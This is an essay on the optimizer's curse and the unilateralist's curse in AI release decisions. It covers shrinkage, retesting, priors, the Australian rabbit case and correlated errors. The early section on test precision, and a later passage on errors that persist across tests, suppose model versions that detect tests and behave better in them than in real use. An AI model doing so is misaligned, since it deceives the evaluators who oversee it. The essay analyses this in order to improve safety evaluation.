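Chance error shrinks as the number of test runs grows. If ten versions are equally flawed, going from 125 runs each to 12,500 removes most of the chance difference that makes one of them look safer. With enough runs, a developer can make this part of the problem as small as it likes.

More runs help much less when training has changed what the test measures. If a model misbehaves in 1% of dilemmas like those it was trained on, testing it on a million more such dilemmas will measure that rate more precisely but won't show how the model behaves in other situations. Tests of a different kind can help, as the separate audits did at Anthropic, but only as long as the developer doesn't train on similar cases. If the developer repeatedly picks the version with the best audit result, chance error inflates the audit score as well.

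When some versions behave better in tests than in real use, a more precise test can lead to a worse choice. Suppose one version misbehaves 8% of the time both in the test and in real use, while a second misbehaves 6% of the time in the test but 15% in real use, because it behaves better when it detects a test. With 125 runs each, the first version would get the better score by chance about one time in four. With 12,500 runs each, the second would score better almost every time, so the developer would almost always choose the version that misbehaves more in real use.

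## Shrinkage and fresh tests as corrections for the optimizer's curse

A developer can correct for the optimizer's curse by lowering each readiness estimate according to how unreliable it is, or by retesting the winning option and ignoring the score that made it win. Smith and Winkler recommended the first method, shrinkage, in which the developer combines each estimate with a prior by Bayes' rule and chooses the option with the highest result. Shrinkage works only as well as the prior allows. Retesting needs no prior, but it requires new tests that don't have the same flaws as the old ones.

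### The shrinkage formula

Let the prior for V be a bell curve with average m and spread τ. Let the estimate R equal V plus an independent, bell-shaped error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ. Estimates then differ from m for two reasons. Real differences in V contribute τ² to their variance (the square of the standard deviation), and errors contribute σ². The share that comes from real differences is

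w = τ² / (τ² + σ²),

and the best guess at V keeps only this share of the distance between the estimate and the prior average:

corrected estimate = m + w · (R − m).

The corrected estimate misses the true value by V − m − w(R − m). The covariance of this error with R is τ² − w(τ² + σ²), which is zero only for this value of w. With bell curves, zero covariance means that the error is independent of R, so it averages zero at every level of the estimate, including very high ones. An unbiased estimate instead has errors that average zero at every level of the true value. Someone who has to act on an estimate knows R but not V, and therefore needs errors that average zero at every level of R.

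Suppose the prior average is −1 and the spread is 1, as for the developer whose earlier models mostly turned out unready. A well-tested system has an estimate of +1.0 with an error of 0.5, and a poorly understood one has an estimate of +2.0 with an error of 2. On the raw estimates, both look ready and the poorly understood system ranks first. For the well-tested system, w is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, so the corrected estimate is −1 + 0.8 · 2 = +0.6. For the poorly understood system, w is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, so the corrected estimate is −1 + 0.2 · 3 = −0.4. After the correction, the well-tested system ranks first and the other should wait. The chance that V is positive is about 91% for the well-tested system and 33% for the poorly understood one.

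With this prior, a corrected estimate is above zero exactly when the raw estimate is above σ². The correction therefore sets a separate action threshold for each level of reliability: +0.25 for the well-tested system, +1 for one with an error of 1, and +4 for the poorly understood one. For the developer that tries ten safety approaches, all truly worth −1 and with independent errors of 1, raising the threshold from zero to +1 cuts the chance of an unjustified release from 82% to 21%. As with any higher threshold, the developer will also hold back more models that are ready. The correction doesn't remove the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic of several developers still decides the outcome even after all of them have shrunk their estimates.

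### When a very high score is a bad sign

The calculation assumed that the developer knew how reliable each estimate was. In 2012 Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed that when reliability varies, the top performer need not be the best. An extreme result can be evidence that luck played an unusually large part in it. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens built on the 2012 result in *When More Selection is Worse* (2017).

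A variation on the example shows the effect. The prior is the same, but nine in ten estimates have an error of 0.5 and one in ten has an error of 3, and nobody can tell which are which.

| Estimate | Chance that it is one of the unreliable ones | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | −0.24 |
| +1 | 14% | +0.41 |
| +2 | 48% | +0.40 |
| +3 | 91% | −0.36 |
| +4 | over 99% | −0.49 |

A developer in this position should release a model that scores +1 and hold back one that scores +3. Reliable tests almost never produce a +3 here, so that score is mostly evidence that the measurement went wrong. The corrected estimate rises again at higher scores but stays below zero until about +9. No single action threshold on the raw score can reproduce this pattern.

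### Why the number of options drops out

Shrinkage corrects for the optimizer's curse without using the number of options, even though the curse grows with that number. In the earlier example with ten approaches, the true values average −1 and both their spread and the error are 1, so the highest estimate averages +1.18. Since w is 0.5, shrinkage reduces this to +0.09, exactly the chosen approach's average true value.

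*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives the general proof. An option's corrected estimate is the average of its true value over all the cases that would have produced the same set of estimates. Because the choice depends only on those estimates, the winning option's average true value given the estimates equals its corrected estimate, and the average disappointment is zero. It also follows that choosing by corrected estimates is at least as good, on average, as choosing by raw ones.

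Many statisticians find this hard to accept. Philip Dawid called it a paradox in 1994, because the standard methods of classical statistics do require an allowance for having picked the largest of several results. *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (Senn, 2008) illustrates the result with 1,000 simulated runs of ten drug treatments each, with a spread of 1 in their true effects and an error of 2 in their measured ones. Senn picked a treatment at random in half the runs and the one with the highest measurement in the other half. The formula predicts that true effects should rise by 0.2 for every unit of measured effect. The simulated figure was 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the winners, so a given measurement implied about the same expected true effect in both groups.

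*Dawid's Selection Paradox* (Senn, 2013) explains why. Anyone who states a prior with a known average, spread and shape claims to know as much as they would learn from thousands of treatments, each measured in an enormous sample. The other nine treatments in the experiment add nothing to that knowledge.

He then describes a case in which selection does matter. Someone takes 200 measurements of a single treatment, splits them at random into ten batches of 20, and reports only the best batch. The other nine batches are measurements of the same treatment, so leaving them out hides relevant information. A company that measures one danger in five ways and relies on the most reassuring result does the same. If each measurement has an independent error of 1, the best of the five is 1.16 too high on average. With w at 0.5, shrinking it as though it were the only measurement still leaves it 0.58 too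 high on average, so the correction should start from all five measurements.

This is close to what people usually mean by p-hacking, which is trying several analyses and reporting the one with the desired result. *Of course Bayesian inference is susceptible to p-hacking* (2025) argues that the classical Bayesian results about when to stop collecting data bear little resemblance to this practice, and that statisticians mislead people when they summarize those results by saying that Bayesian inference is immune to p-hacking in general. Harville's *Bayesian Inference Is Unaffected by Selection: Fact or Fiction?* (2022) examines an alternative that adjusts for selection.

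The disagreement is partly about what a correction should achieve. Rasines and Young (2020), in *Bayesian selective inference*, argue that an adjustment is generally necessary if conclusions are to be approximately valid under repeated sampling. This is stricter than requiring conclusions to be right on average over the prior. If all ten safety approaches happen to be worth −1, the winner's average estimate of +0.54 shrinks to −0.23, which is still 0.77 too high. If the developer's prior is correct, such errors are offset on average by cases where the true values are higher than it expected. That offers some reassurance to a developer making hundreds of small choices, but much less to one making a single decision it can't undo.

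### Where the prior comes from

Ben-Haim accepts the mathematics of the Bayesian solution but questions where the probabilities would come from. In medicine, the Cochrane database is a fairly good source because it holds the results of a great many past trials. *Let's Take About 15% Of The Top There* (2025) uses these results as a prior for the next trial. The results, each divided by its own typical error, have a standard deviation of about 2.32. Using that as the spread of the prior gives w = 2.32²/(2.32² + 1) = 0.84, hence the advice to take roughly 15% off a new result.

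The 2.32 in this calculation describes measured results, which include chance error. Removing that error gives a reduction of about 19%. The distribution also has fatter tails than a bell curve, as noted in the post. These corrections are modest and leave the number usable, but they depend on the new trial resembling the old ones.

A developer of a first-of-its-kind AI system has no comparable archive. There are few earlier models, they differ from the new one in the respects that matter most, and nobody learned their exact true values, even after release. Different people could reasonably hold quite different priors. The table below applies several of these priors to the two systems from the worked example.

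| Prior average | Prior spread | Well-tested system (estimate +1.0, error 0.5) | Poorly understood system (estimate +2.0, error 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.4 | −0.22 | −0.88 |
| −1 | 1 | +0.60 | −0.40 |
| −1 | 2 | +0.88 | +0.50 |
| −1 | 4 | +0.97 | +1.40 |
| 0 | 1 | +0.80 | +0.40 |
| −3 | 1 | +0.20 | −2.00 |

The well-tested system counts as ready under every prior except the first. Depending on the prior, the other system ranges from clearly unready to the better choice of the two. Good evidence makes the prior nearly irrelevant, so disputes about priors are worst for systems with little evidence, which are also the ones that most need a prior.

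Vague priors don't solve this problem, because a very wide prior barely changes the estimates. Someone who adopts one out of modesty is assuming that enormous true values are common. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out that a prior wider than the real spread leaves part of the curse in place. If the true values of ten approaches have a spread of 0.5 but the developer assumes a spread of 1, the developer will shrink the average winning estimate from +0.72 to only −0.14, when it should be −0.66.

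### Learning the prior from the options

A developer with many options can estimate the prior from the options themselves, using what statisticians call a hierarchical model. The average of the estimates serves as an estimate of m. Their variance should be about τ² + σ², so subtracting the known error variance σ² gives an estimate of τ². If the estimates vary no more than chance error would explain, the estimate of τ² is zero and every estimate shrinks all the way to the group average. Smith and Winkler proposed a model of this kind, in which estimates move toward a weighted average of the original prior mean and the group mean.

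Gelman used the same approach in his 2007 paper with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu, and compared it in simulations with a second remedy, the parametric bootstrap. The bootstrap treats the estimates as the true values, adds fresh simulated errors, repeats the choice many times and measures how far the winners are overestimated, and the analyst then subtracts that amount. The bootstrap tends to correct too little because estimates are more spread out than the true values, which makes the simulated options easier to tell apart than the real ones.

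Ten safety approaches give a hierarchical model rather little data. If the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the variance of the ten estimates should be about 1 when the true values are all equal, 1.25 when the true values have a standard deviation of 0.5, and 5 when it is 2. A variance calculated from ten values is typically off by nearly half, so the developer could recognise the last case but would have almost no chance of telling the first two apart.

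Senn also found that the correction depends on how the prior variance is divided. Chemically similar drugs tend to have similar effects, so he let part of the variance lie between families of compounds and the rest between compounds within a family. In his example the best compound measures 3, the others in its family average 1, and the error variance is half the prior variance. Ignoring the family, the corrected figure is 2. If the family has five members and all of the prior variance lies between families, the figure falls to about 1.3, because the five compounds must then be equally good and the best one's lead is due to measurement error. If three-quarters of the prior variance lies within the family, the figure is about 2.1, slightly higher than when the family is ignored. Data from one family provide little evidence about which split is right, and Senn called this dependence on the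 prior disturbing. Dawid himself warned, in a remark under Senn's 2013 post, that choosing the quantity of interest by looking for the best result can enormously increase the sensitivity to the prior.

Shrinking AI systems' scores toward a group average doesn't correct an error that the whole group shares. If a set of tests makes all ten versions of a model look better by 0.5, the group average also rises by 0.5, and the shrunken scores keep the whole error. A hierarchical model can help a developer estimate how much better the leading version is than the others, but the developer still needs evidence from outside the group to judge whether any version is ready.

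### Is a numerical prior worth having?

Some people who compare charities and social programmes object more broadly to the Bayesian remedy. They call it a "wrong-way reduction", and say it replaces a hard, messy problem with a formula that creates more trouble than it removes. In a spreadsheet, a 2% probability based on a hunch looks the same as one based on thousands of past cases, and people forget the difference. The critics would rather examine a decision through several models, distrust options that do well in only one, and put more resources into gathering information. GiveWell, which recommends charities, looked for a numerical adjustment for the curse, found nothing promising, and continued to scrutinise its evidence by other means.

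Defenders of priors reply that people who judge informally also rank their options. If someone considers twenty options and picks the one that feels best, that feeling is partly error, so the curse applies even without numbers. An option that does well in most of the models may also have been lucky in which models were chosen. The defenders add that Bayesian reasoning already recommends gathering information and consulting several models, and that someone who finds several priors reasonable can average them.

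The last reply is the weakest, since the average depends on weights that are no easier to justify than the priors were. But the critics mainly object to precise numbers, and the direction of the correction is much more certain than its size. Every prior in the table lowers the estimate for the poorly understood system more than the estimate for the well-tested one. A developer can use the formula without trusting any single answer by checking whether the decision changes across the priors that informed people hold. The decision on the well-tested system is the same for everyone except those who were almost certain in advance that it would be unready. The decision on the other system depends on which of these priors is used, which is a reason to run more tests before deciding.

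A commenter under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* suggests discounting estimates more when the reasoning behind them is longer and more complicated, as a rougher substitute for using a prior. This rule doesn't specify the size of the discount, but it would probably have moved most of the estimates discussed here in the right direction.

### Pessimistic rules

Ben-Haim offers a method that dispenses with the prior altogether. The decision-maker sets a minimum acceptable value and asks how wrong an estimate could be before the true value fell below it. Measured in units of the typical error, this margin is

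(R − minimum) / σ.

With a minimum of zero, the well-tested system has a margin of 2 and the poorly understood one a margin of 1, so the ranking agrees with the shrinkage formula under the original prior. If the decision-maker instead requires V to be at least +1, the well-tested system has no margin and the other has a margin of 0.5. The ranking switches at a minimum of about +0.67, so an ambitious developer who demands more than that would favour the riskier system.

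A margin alone doesn't correct for the number of options, because someone must still decide how large it should be. Suppose a developer has ten approaches, each truly worth −1 and each with an error of 1, and requires a margin of 2. The chance that at least one qualifies is about 1.3%, compared with 82% with no margin. But an approach truly worth +1 would pass only 16% of the time. Some proposals raise the required margin as the number of options grows, which controls false alarms but makes it increasingly hard for a good option to qualify.

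A more radical rule is to judge each action by the most pessimistic hypothesis that is still credible. Suppose a developer thinks it 95% likely that its tests are sound and V is +2, and 5% likely that the tests missed something terrible and V is −10. The average is +1.4, which favours release, but a developer following the pessimistic rule would use the −10 and wait. The rule is appealing when mistakes are permanent, because the average depends heavily on the 5% estimate, and a developer has little basis for distinguishing 5% from 20%, which would bring the average down to −0.4.

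The difficulty is deciding which hypotheses count as credible. If the standard is loose, someone can always describe a catastrophe, and nothing is ever ready. Waiting also has worst cases. If it is credible that a rival will soon cause a disaster that this model could have prevented, V might be +20, and a rule that considers only the worst outcome could favour release. Pessimism does not prevent selection effects either. Among many options, the one with the mildest worst case may be the one whose flaws nobody has looked for. The rule therefore works best when people search for problems equally hard in every option, or harder in the leading one.

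### Testing the winner again

Fresh tests avoid the argument about priors. The developer picks the best option with one set of tests, A, then estimates its value only from a second set, B. If the errors in B are unbiased and independent of those in A, the option's luck in A doesn't affect its result in B. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that whichever option wins on A, its B estimate has an average error of zero, so the average error over all possible winners is also zero.

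Among ten approaches that are each worth −1, the one that scores highest averages +0.54 on the first test and −1 on a fresh test. Its fresh score is positive only 16% of the time. For the ten versions that each misbehave in 8% of runs, the version with the lowest measured rate would misbehave in an average of 8% of 125 new runs, compared with 4.5% in the runs used to choose it.

AI developers routinely use this method when they keep some data out of training and use it to judge the finished model. It also improved Q-learning, a training algorithm in which an AI system learns by trial and error what each action is worth. The system updates its estimates using the highest estimate among the actions available next. That estimate tends to be too high, so the system learns inflated values. Van Hasselt's variant, Double Q-learning, keeps two sets of estimates from different data, chooses the action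 with one set and takes its value from the other. It learned faster in his experiments.

When the total amount of testing is fixed, reserving tests for a second stage leaves fewer for choosing among the approaches. Suppose the true values of the ten approaches have a spread of 1, and the full budget would give each estimate an error of 1. If the developer uses the whole budget to choose, the chosen approach is worth +0.09 on average. If the developer reserves half of every approach's tests for the second stage, the first-stage error rises to 1.41 and the average falls to −0.11. However, only the winner needs a second test, so the developer can instead divide the budget into eleven equal parts, one for each approach and one for retesting the winner. The average is then +0.06, which avoids most of the loss.

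The second stage becomes another search if the developer keeps testing approaches until one passes. If the winner fails its fresh test, the developer will be tempted to give the runner-up its own fresh test, and then the next approach. Once all ten have been tested, the chance that at least one has passed is back at 82%. Even a single fresh test leaves the milder selection effect that comes from acting only on positive results. Shrinkage can correct for that if there is a usable prior.

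### Errors that survive a fresh test

All of this requires the second set of tests to have different errors from the first. Suppose both sets miss the same class of dangerous behaviour, and this raises every approach's estimate by 0.5. The winner's fresh score will average −0.5 instead of −1, and it will be positive 31% of the time. Adding more runs to the retest would not reduce this error.

The problem is worse when the repeated error differs between approaches, because the first stage then selects for it. Suppose each approach is worth −1 and its total error has a variance of 1, as before. Half of that variance is now chance, which varies from test to test, and half comes from something that both sets of tests get wrong about that particular approach. For instance, one approach might teach the model to recognise tests of this style and behave well in them. The winner will tend to have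 benefited from both kinds of error. A fresh test removes only the benefit from chance, so half of the optimizer's curse remains. The winner's result on the fresh test averages −0.23 and is positive about 40% of the time.

Denrell and colleagues simulated this kind of selection over a long time. They gave each of 50 firms either high or low skill, with equal probability, and added luck to its performance. Each period, new firms replaced the worst-performing tenth. When firms drew new luck every period, the share of highly skilled firms kept rising. When firms kept their initial luck for life, the share still rose if luck followed a bell curve. But if this lifelong luck was occasionally enormous, the share rose at first and then fell back to nearly 50%, because the firms that lasted longest had been hugely lucky, and that much luck could keep a firm of either skill level in business.

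A model that has passed twenty rounds of similar safety tests resembles one of those old firms. Its record is impressive if the rounds have independent errors. But if all twenty can miss the same kind of flaw, a model with that flaw would have passed every round, while competitors with more visible flaws were eliminated. A fresh test is one prone to different errors from the earlier tests, such as one that uses evidence from supervised real use or from examining the model's internal workings instead of its answers.

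## The unilateralist's curse: why the most optimistic actor decides

Shrinkage and fresh tests help a developer judge its own system, but they give it no control over what other developers do. If five developers could each release a system with the same dangerous new ability, one positive readiness estimate is enough for a release, even if the other four developers decide against it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how often someone takes a harmful step in situations like this, even when all the developers want only what is best for everyone.

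### The model

N actors are considering the same step, whose true value is V. Each actor's estimate of that value equals V plus an error d. The errors are independent and follow the same distribution, and F(x) is the chance that an error is at most x. Each actor goes ahead if its estimate is positive, and the step happens if at least one actor goes ahead.

An actor holds back when V + d is zero or less, which means that d is no larger than −V. The chance of this is F(−V). Because the errors are independent, the chance that all N actors hold back is F(−V) multiplied by itself N times. The step therefore happens with probability

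P = 1 − F(−V)^N.

Take a step with a true value of −1 and errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. F(1) is about 0.841, so a single actor would go ahead by mistake 16% of the time. With four actors the chance that somebody does is 49.9% (the paper has it passing 50% at this point, which is a hair early), and with five it is 58%. The same formula gives the chances for other steps:

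| True value of the step | 1 actor | 2 actors | 5 actors | 10 actors | 20 actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 84% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| −0.5 | 31% | 52% | 84% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| −1 | 16% | 29% | 58% | 82% | 97% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 4.5% | 11% | 21% | 37% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 2.7% |

An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), includes a proof that P always climbs toward 100% as the number of actors grows, unless the step is so bad that nobody could make a large enough mistake to think it good. The climb is slow for very bad steps, and a step worth −3 would need more than 500 actors to reach an even chance. The average loss, which is the chance of the step multiplied by the harm it does, is largest for steps of moderate harm, because slightly harmful steps happen nearly every time but do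 little damage, and terrible ones seldom look good to anyone. With five actors, the average loss peaks at about 0.58, when V is close to −1.

Extra actors also make it less likely that a good step is missed, as the first row of the table shows. A lone actor misses a step worth +1 about 16% of the time, whereas five actors all miss it only about once in 10,000 tries. Suppose half of all steps are worth +1 and half −1. One actor then gains 0.34 per step on average. A second actor doesn't change this average, because the additional good and bad steps cancel out. Adding more actors lowers the average gain, to 0.21 with five and 0.09 with ten. By then almost every good step would be taken anyway, so another actor mainly adds another chance of a mistake.

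### What the model assumes

The result depends on several premises that can fail separately. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about groups that campaign for the welfare of AI systems, sets out each one.

Bostrom and colleagues assume that the actors share a goal. If they all knew V, they would agree on what to do, so any disagreement comes from their errors. Without a shared goal, an actor might take a harmful step because it benefits them, even though it hurts others, and better information wouldn't solve that problem. Bostrom and colleagues also assume that the step is worth the same whoever takes it.

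Each actor can act alone, and the others can't prevent it or easily undo the result. Even reversible mistakes can do damage, because the harm may come before anyone notices, and actors who disagree may keep undoing each other's work. The effect weakens gradually as a step requires more participants. If a step worth −1 needed two of the five actors, it would happen 18% of the time instead of 58%. With ten actors, the figure would rise to 49%, so requiring a second actor gives little protection when there are many who might join.

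The curse can affect even good judges, as long as they sometimes make mistakes. The essay gives the example of ten organisations that each judge a tricky question correctly 90% of the time. If the right answer is to hold back, the chance that all ten do so is about 35%. If critics looked for flaws in their reasoning and this raised each organisation's reliability to 97%, the chance would be about 74%. In the model with five actors and a step worth −1, halving the typical error from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of a mistake from 58% to 11%.

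Real actors also differ in reliability. Suppose four of the five have an error of 1 and the last has an error of 2. The last one will go ahead by mistake 31% of the time, about twice as often as any of the others, and the chance that at least one of the five will do so rises to 65%. According to the essay, an actor prone to misjudging a plan may also be prone to carrying it out badly, which would make the step less valuable when taken by the actor most likely to take it. Differences in risk tolerance have a similar effect, because the actor most willing to take risks will go ahead on a less favorable estimate than the others would need.

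Finally, the actors decide independently, each following its own estimate without allowing for what the others might know. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments that tested whether people behave this way, with 1,518 participants in total, including elected policymakers, doctors and AI researchers. The participants in each situation had the same goal but different information, and any one of them could make a risky event happen. People often did so when their own information made the event look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. Some held back because they didn't want sole responsibility for a bad outcome, which partly offset the effect, but overall people still acted too often.

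### Good intentions and unbiased estimates

No actor in the model is selfish, and their estimates are unbiased, so an error of +1.5 is exactly as likely as an error of −1.5. The result is still skewed toward action because any one actor can go ahead alone. A single large optimistic error is therefore enough to cause action, and other actors' pessimistic errors can't prevent it.

Bias and self-interest can make things worse, but they are separate problems. An optimistic actor might well take a bad step even if no one else could take it. Pessimism can help, but a fixed amount is eventually too little as the group grows. If all five actors underestimate the step by 0.5 on top of their random errors, the chance that a step worth −1 happens falls from 58% to 29%. With 20 equally pessimistic actors, it is 75%. Some proposals therefore have each actor raise its threshold for acting as the number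 of other actors increases.

The model doesn't assume that anyone is incompetent, so a developer can't assume that careful, well-meaning staff protect it from the curse. In a group of equally good judges, whoever happens to make the largest optimistic error this time will take the step, and to that judge the error will feel like a sound assessment.

### Rabbits in Australia

Of the historical examples Bostrom and colleagues give, the European rabbit in Australia has the clearest bad outcome. As they tell it, the country had virtually no wild rabbits in the mid-nineteenth century, although many people could have introduced them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, brought some over to hunt, and reportedly said a few rabbits "could do little harm". Within about 50 years rabbits had spread over two-thirds of the continent, according to the National Museum of Australia. At least 150 million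 live there now, and they cost the economy more than $200 million a year.

Genetic evidence supports Austin's role. *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022) analysed DNA from 62 rabbits across the mainland and found that 57 descended from a single introduction. Its origin matches that of the 24 rabbits Austin's brother shipped from the west of England in 1859.

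But others had released rabbits before Austin, so he wasn't one optimist among many people who held back. Alves and colleagues cite records of more than 90 earlier importations, at least 30% of which ended in releases into the wild. Those rabbits were mostly domestic, and they either died out or stayed near their release sites. Austin's had wild ancestry and were probably better suited to the conditions. So the value of releasing rabbits depended on who released them, while the model assumes it is the same for everyone. The model also assumes that everyone acts for the common good, but Austin wanted rabbits to shoot.

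Whether a release led to disaster depended largely on the kind of rabbit. Many people seem to have thought a release harmless, and each new one brought another chance that the rabbits would be of a kind that could spread. The risk accumulates as it does in the model, except that here much of the chance came from the rabbits rather than from errors in people's judgment. Anyone who checked the record in 1859 would have found more than 25 releases and no disaster, but that record was misleading because almost all of those releases used rabbits of a kind that could not spread.

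The case better illustrates the power to act alone. Austin needed nobody's agreement, and Australians have failed to reverse the result with traps, viruses or a fence more than 3,000 kilometres long.

### The winner's curse and the choice among options

The unilateralist's curse closely resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder with the most optimistic experts tends to win. The three oil-company employees who first described the winner's curse remarked, as Thaler quotes them, that a company that outbids two or three rivals may feel fine, but one that outbids 50 should feel ill. In *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, Bazerman and Samuelson reported an experiment with jars of coins, which found that increasing either the number of bidders or the uncertainty about the item's value made the winner's curse more likely and more severe. The number of actors and the size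 of their errors play the same roles in the unilateralist's curse.

A bidder in an auction wants the item for itself and bears the loss if it pays too much. Companies that keep overpaying therefore have a strong reason to learn, and those that don't learn may run out of money. An actor in the unilateralist's model, by contrast, is trying to benefit everyone, and its mistakes harm everyone. It also doesn't have to beat the others, as a bidder does. Its estimate only has to be above zero, so several actors may go ahead, or none.

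*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents an economic model as a formal version of the unilateralist's curse, but the model describes a different mechanism. Two AI developers are in a race, and a catastrophe caused by either would harm both. A developer that considers its own project safer has more reason to hurry the worse it expects a catastrophe to be, because it wants to finish before its careless rival. This pressure comes from fear of what the rival will do and would exist even if there were only one rival and nobody made random errors, whereas no actor in the 2016 model worries about the others.

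The connection with the optimizer's curse is much closer, because the mathematics is the same. If a developer has N equally bad options, its estimate of each is the true value V plus an independent error, and it goes ahead if the highest estimate is positive. The same calculation applies when N actors each judge a single step. Ten actors therefore have an 82% chance of taking a step worth −1, the same chance that a developer with ten unready safety approaches would release under one of them. A textbook table in *The Winner's Curse and Linkage* shows how far bidders should lower their estimates because the most optimistic bidder tends to win. Its corrections match the overestimates for the best-looking of N equally good options, such as 1.54 standard deviations for ten.

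The two situations still differ in practice in two ways. A wider search may turn up a better option, but adding actors only makes the step they are judging more likely to happen, without improving it. The developer also has all its estimates and can compare, average or shrink them. The actors usually have one estimate each, and the information that would show the highest one to be an outlier is scattered among people who may never talk to each other.

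### Both curses at once

AI developers can be subject to both effects, because several companies may each be searching through several candidates. Suppose k developers have n candidates each, all with the same true value V and all with independent errors. The chance that at least one candidate looks ready to the developer that made it is then

1 − F(−V)^(k·n).

In effect there are k·n chances for a lucky error. The figures below assume an error of 1 and an action threshold of zero.

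| True value of every candidate | One estimate | Five developers, one candidate each | One developer, ten candidates | Five developers, ten candidates each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 82% | over 99.9% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 11% | 21% | 68% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 6.5% |

A candidate worth −2 is clearly unready, and a single test would nearly always catch it. But a developer choosing among ten such candidates has a one in five chance of releasing one. If five developers do the same, the chance that at least one of them releases an unready candidate rises to about two in three, even though each uses the same test and standard as before.

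The row for −2 also applies when every candidate is worth −1 and developers have corrected for the optimizer's curse by raising their action threshold to +1, because in both cases a candidate is released only if it is overestimated by more than 2. Each developer could fairly say that its process works well, since its chance of an unjustified release has fallen to 21%. The chance that at least one of the five developers makes an unjustified release is still 68%.

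Fifty independent errors is an extreme assumption, because candidates at one company have a lot in common and companies borrow one another's tests. Better evidence greatly reduces the problem in any case. If the typical error were 0.5 instead of 1, the 68% would drop below 0.2%.

### When the actors make the same mistakes

Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge in a note to the 2013 version that real actors are unlikely to have independent information. Developers may use the same public tests, read the same research and hire from the same universities. Their errors would then be partly shared.

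Suppose the errors of any two actors have a correlation of 0.5. If each actor's total error has a standard deviation of 1, half the variance is shared and half is private, so each part has a standard deviation of about 0.71. For five actors and a step worth −1, the chance that somebody goes ahead is about 41%, compared with 58% if their errors were independent. For ten actors, it falls from 82% to about 54%. If the errors were entirely shared, it would be 16% for a group of any size. For five developers with ten candidates each, a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of the 50 errors lowers the chance from 68% to about 30%.

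Correlation therefore weakens the unilateralist's curse, and the model with independent errors arguably exaggerates it. But with a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one of the five actors takes the step depends heavily on the error they share. The chance is 87% when the shared error is one standard deviation too optimistic, 34% when it is zero, and 4% when it is one standard deviation too pessimistic. The bad steps that remain tend to happen when something has misled the whole group, which makes them harder to catch.

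Agreement among the actors also becomes weaker evidence when their errors are correlated. All five would judge a step worth −1 to be good in about 1 in 10,000 cases if their errors were independent, but in about 150 in 10,000 if the errors had a correlation of 0.5. An outsider who saw five companies judge such a step to be good might correctly conclude that no single optimist was forcing the decision on the rest, but the step would still be harmful.

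Comparing the estimates doesn't reveal the shared error either, because they differ only in their private errors. Someone who used those differences to judge the estimates' reliability would calculate a typical error of about 0.71 when it is really 1, and would trust the group too much. Giving the decision to a different actor doesn't remove the shared error, since all five estimates contain it equally.

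## Whether careful reasoning by each actor removes the curse

The calculations so far assume that each actor goes ahead on any positive estimate, as though nobody else were judging the same step. An actor that takes the others into account can do better, even if it never speaks to them. Bostrom and colleagues take this idea from auctions. A sensible bidder offers what it would expect the item to be worth if its bid won, which is less than its first estimate because winning means that the other bidders valued the item less. Economists call this bid shading.

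### The decisive case

Five developers are each deciding whether to release a system with the same dangerous new ability. Each developer's choice matters only if the other four all hold back, because a single release is enough to make the ability available. Each should therefore ask what a release would be worth in that case.

The fifth developer's decision changes the outcome only if the other four have considered the same step and decided against it. Their refusals may reflect pessimistic errors, but they also make it more likely that the fifth developer has made an optimistic one. The developer can assume that the others have held back without knowing whether they have, because if any of them has gone ahead, the developer's decision doesn't affect the outcome.

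The same reasoning applies in reverse to the spoiler case, in which any one actor can block a good step. A veto matters only if everyone else is in favour, and their agreement is evidence that the step is good. An actor with a veto should therefore let through some steps that it judges slightly harmful.

### Finding the threshold

How much more cautious an actor should be depends on the number of actors, the size of their errors and the prior. In Bostrom and colleagues' worked example, the prior for V has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. All N actors use the same action threshold, T.

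An actor whose estimate is exactly T should be indifferent between acting and waiting. If it expected to gain by acting, the threshold would be too high, and if it expected to lose, the threshold would be too low. The condition for T is therefore that the average true value is zero, given that one's own estimate equals T and the other N − 1 estimates are all below it:

∫ V · f(V) · f(T − V) · F(T − V)^(N−1) dV = 0.

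Here f is the bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and F(x) is the chance that an error is at most x. The integral weights each possible V by how common it is under the prior, how readily it would produce an estimate of T, and how likely all the other actors would then be to hold back. The same equation gives the common threshold with the best average result for the group. Since the actors share a goal, no single actor would want to depart from that threshold.

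With two actors, the average true value at the threshold has a simple form:

T/2 − h(T/√6) / √6,

where h(x) is the height of the bell curve at x divided by the chance of a value below x. The first term is ordinary shrinkage, which halves the estimate because the prior and the error have the same spread. The second is the discount for the other actor's refusal. When T is 0.54, both terms are about 0.27 and cancel out. For four actors, the threshold is about 1. Shrinkage turns an estimate of 1 into 0.5, and the refusal of three others takes away the rest.

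Shrinkage alone would change no decisions here, because the prior average is zero. It moves every estimate halfway to zero, so a positive estimate stays positive and the actor still goes ahead. If the prior average were −1, shrinkage would raise the threshold to +1, but the threshold would be the same for a lone actor as for each of ten. The threshold depends on the number of actors only if each actor considers the case in which its own decision is decisive.

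The table compares results when actors use a threshold of zero, when they use the best threshold, and when they can all see one another's estimates and act on the average.

| Actors | Best threshold | Bad step (−1) taken, threshold of zero | Bad step taken, best threshold | Good step (+1) missed, best threshold | Either mistake, acting on the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
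| 2 | 0.54 | 29% | 12% | 10% | 8% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 50% | 9% | 6% | 2% |
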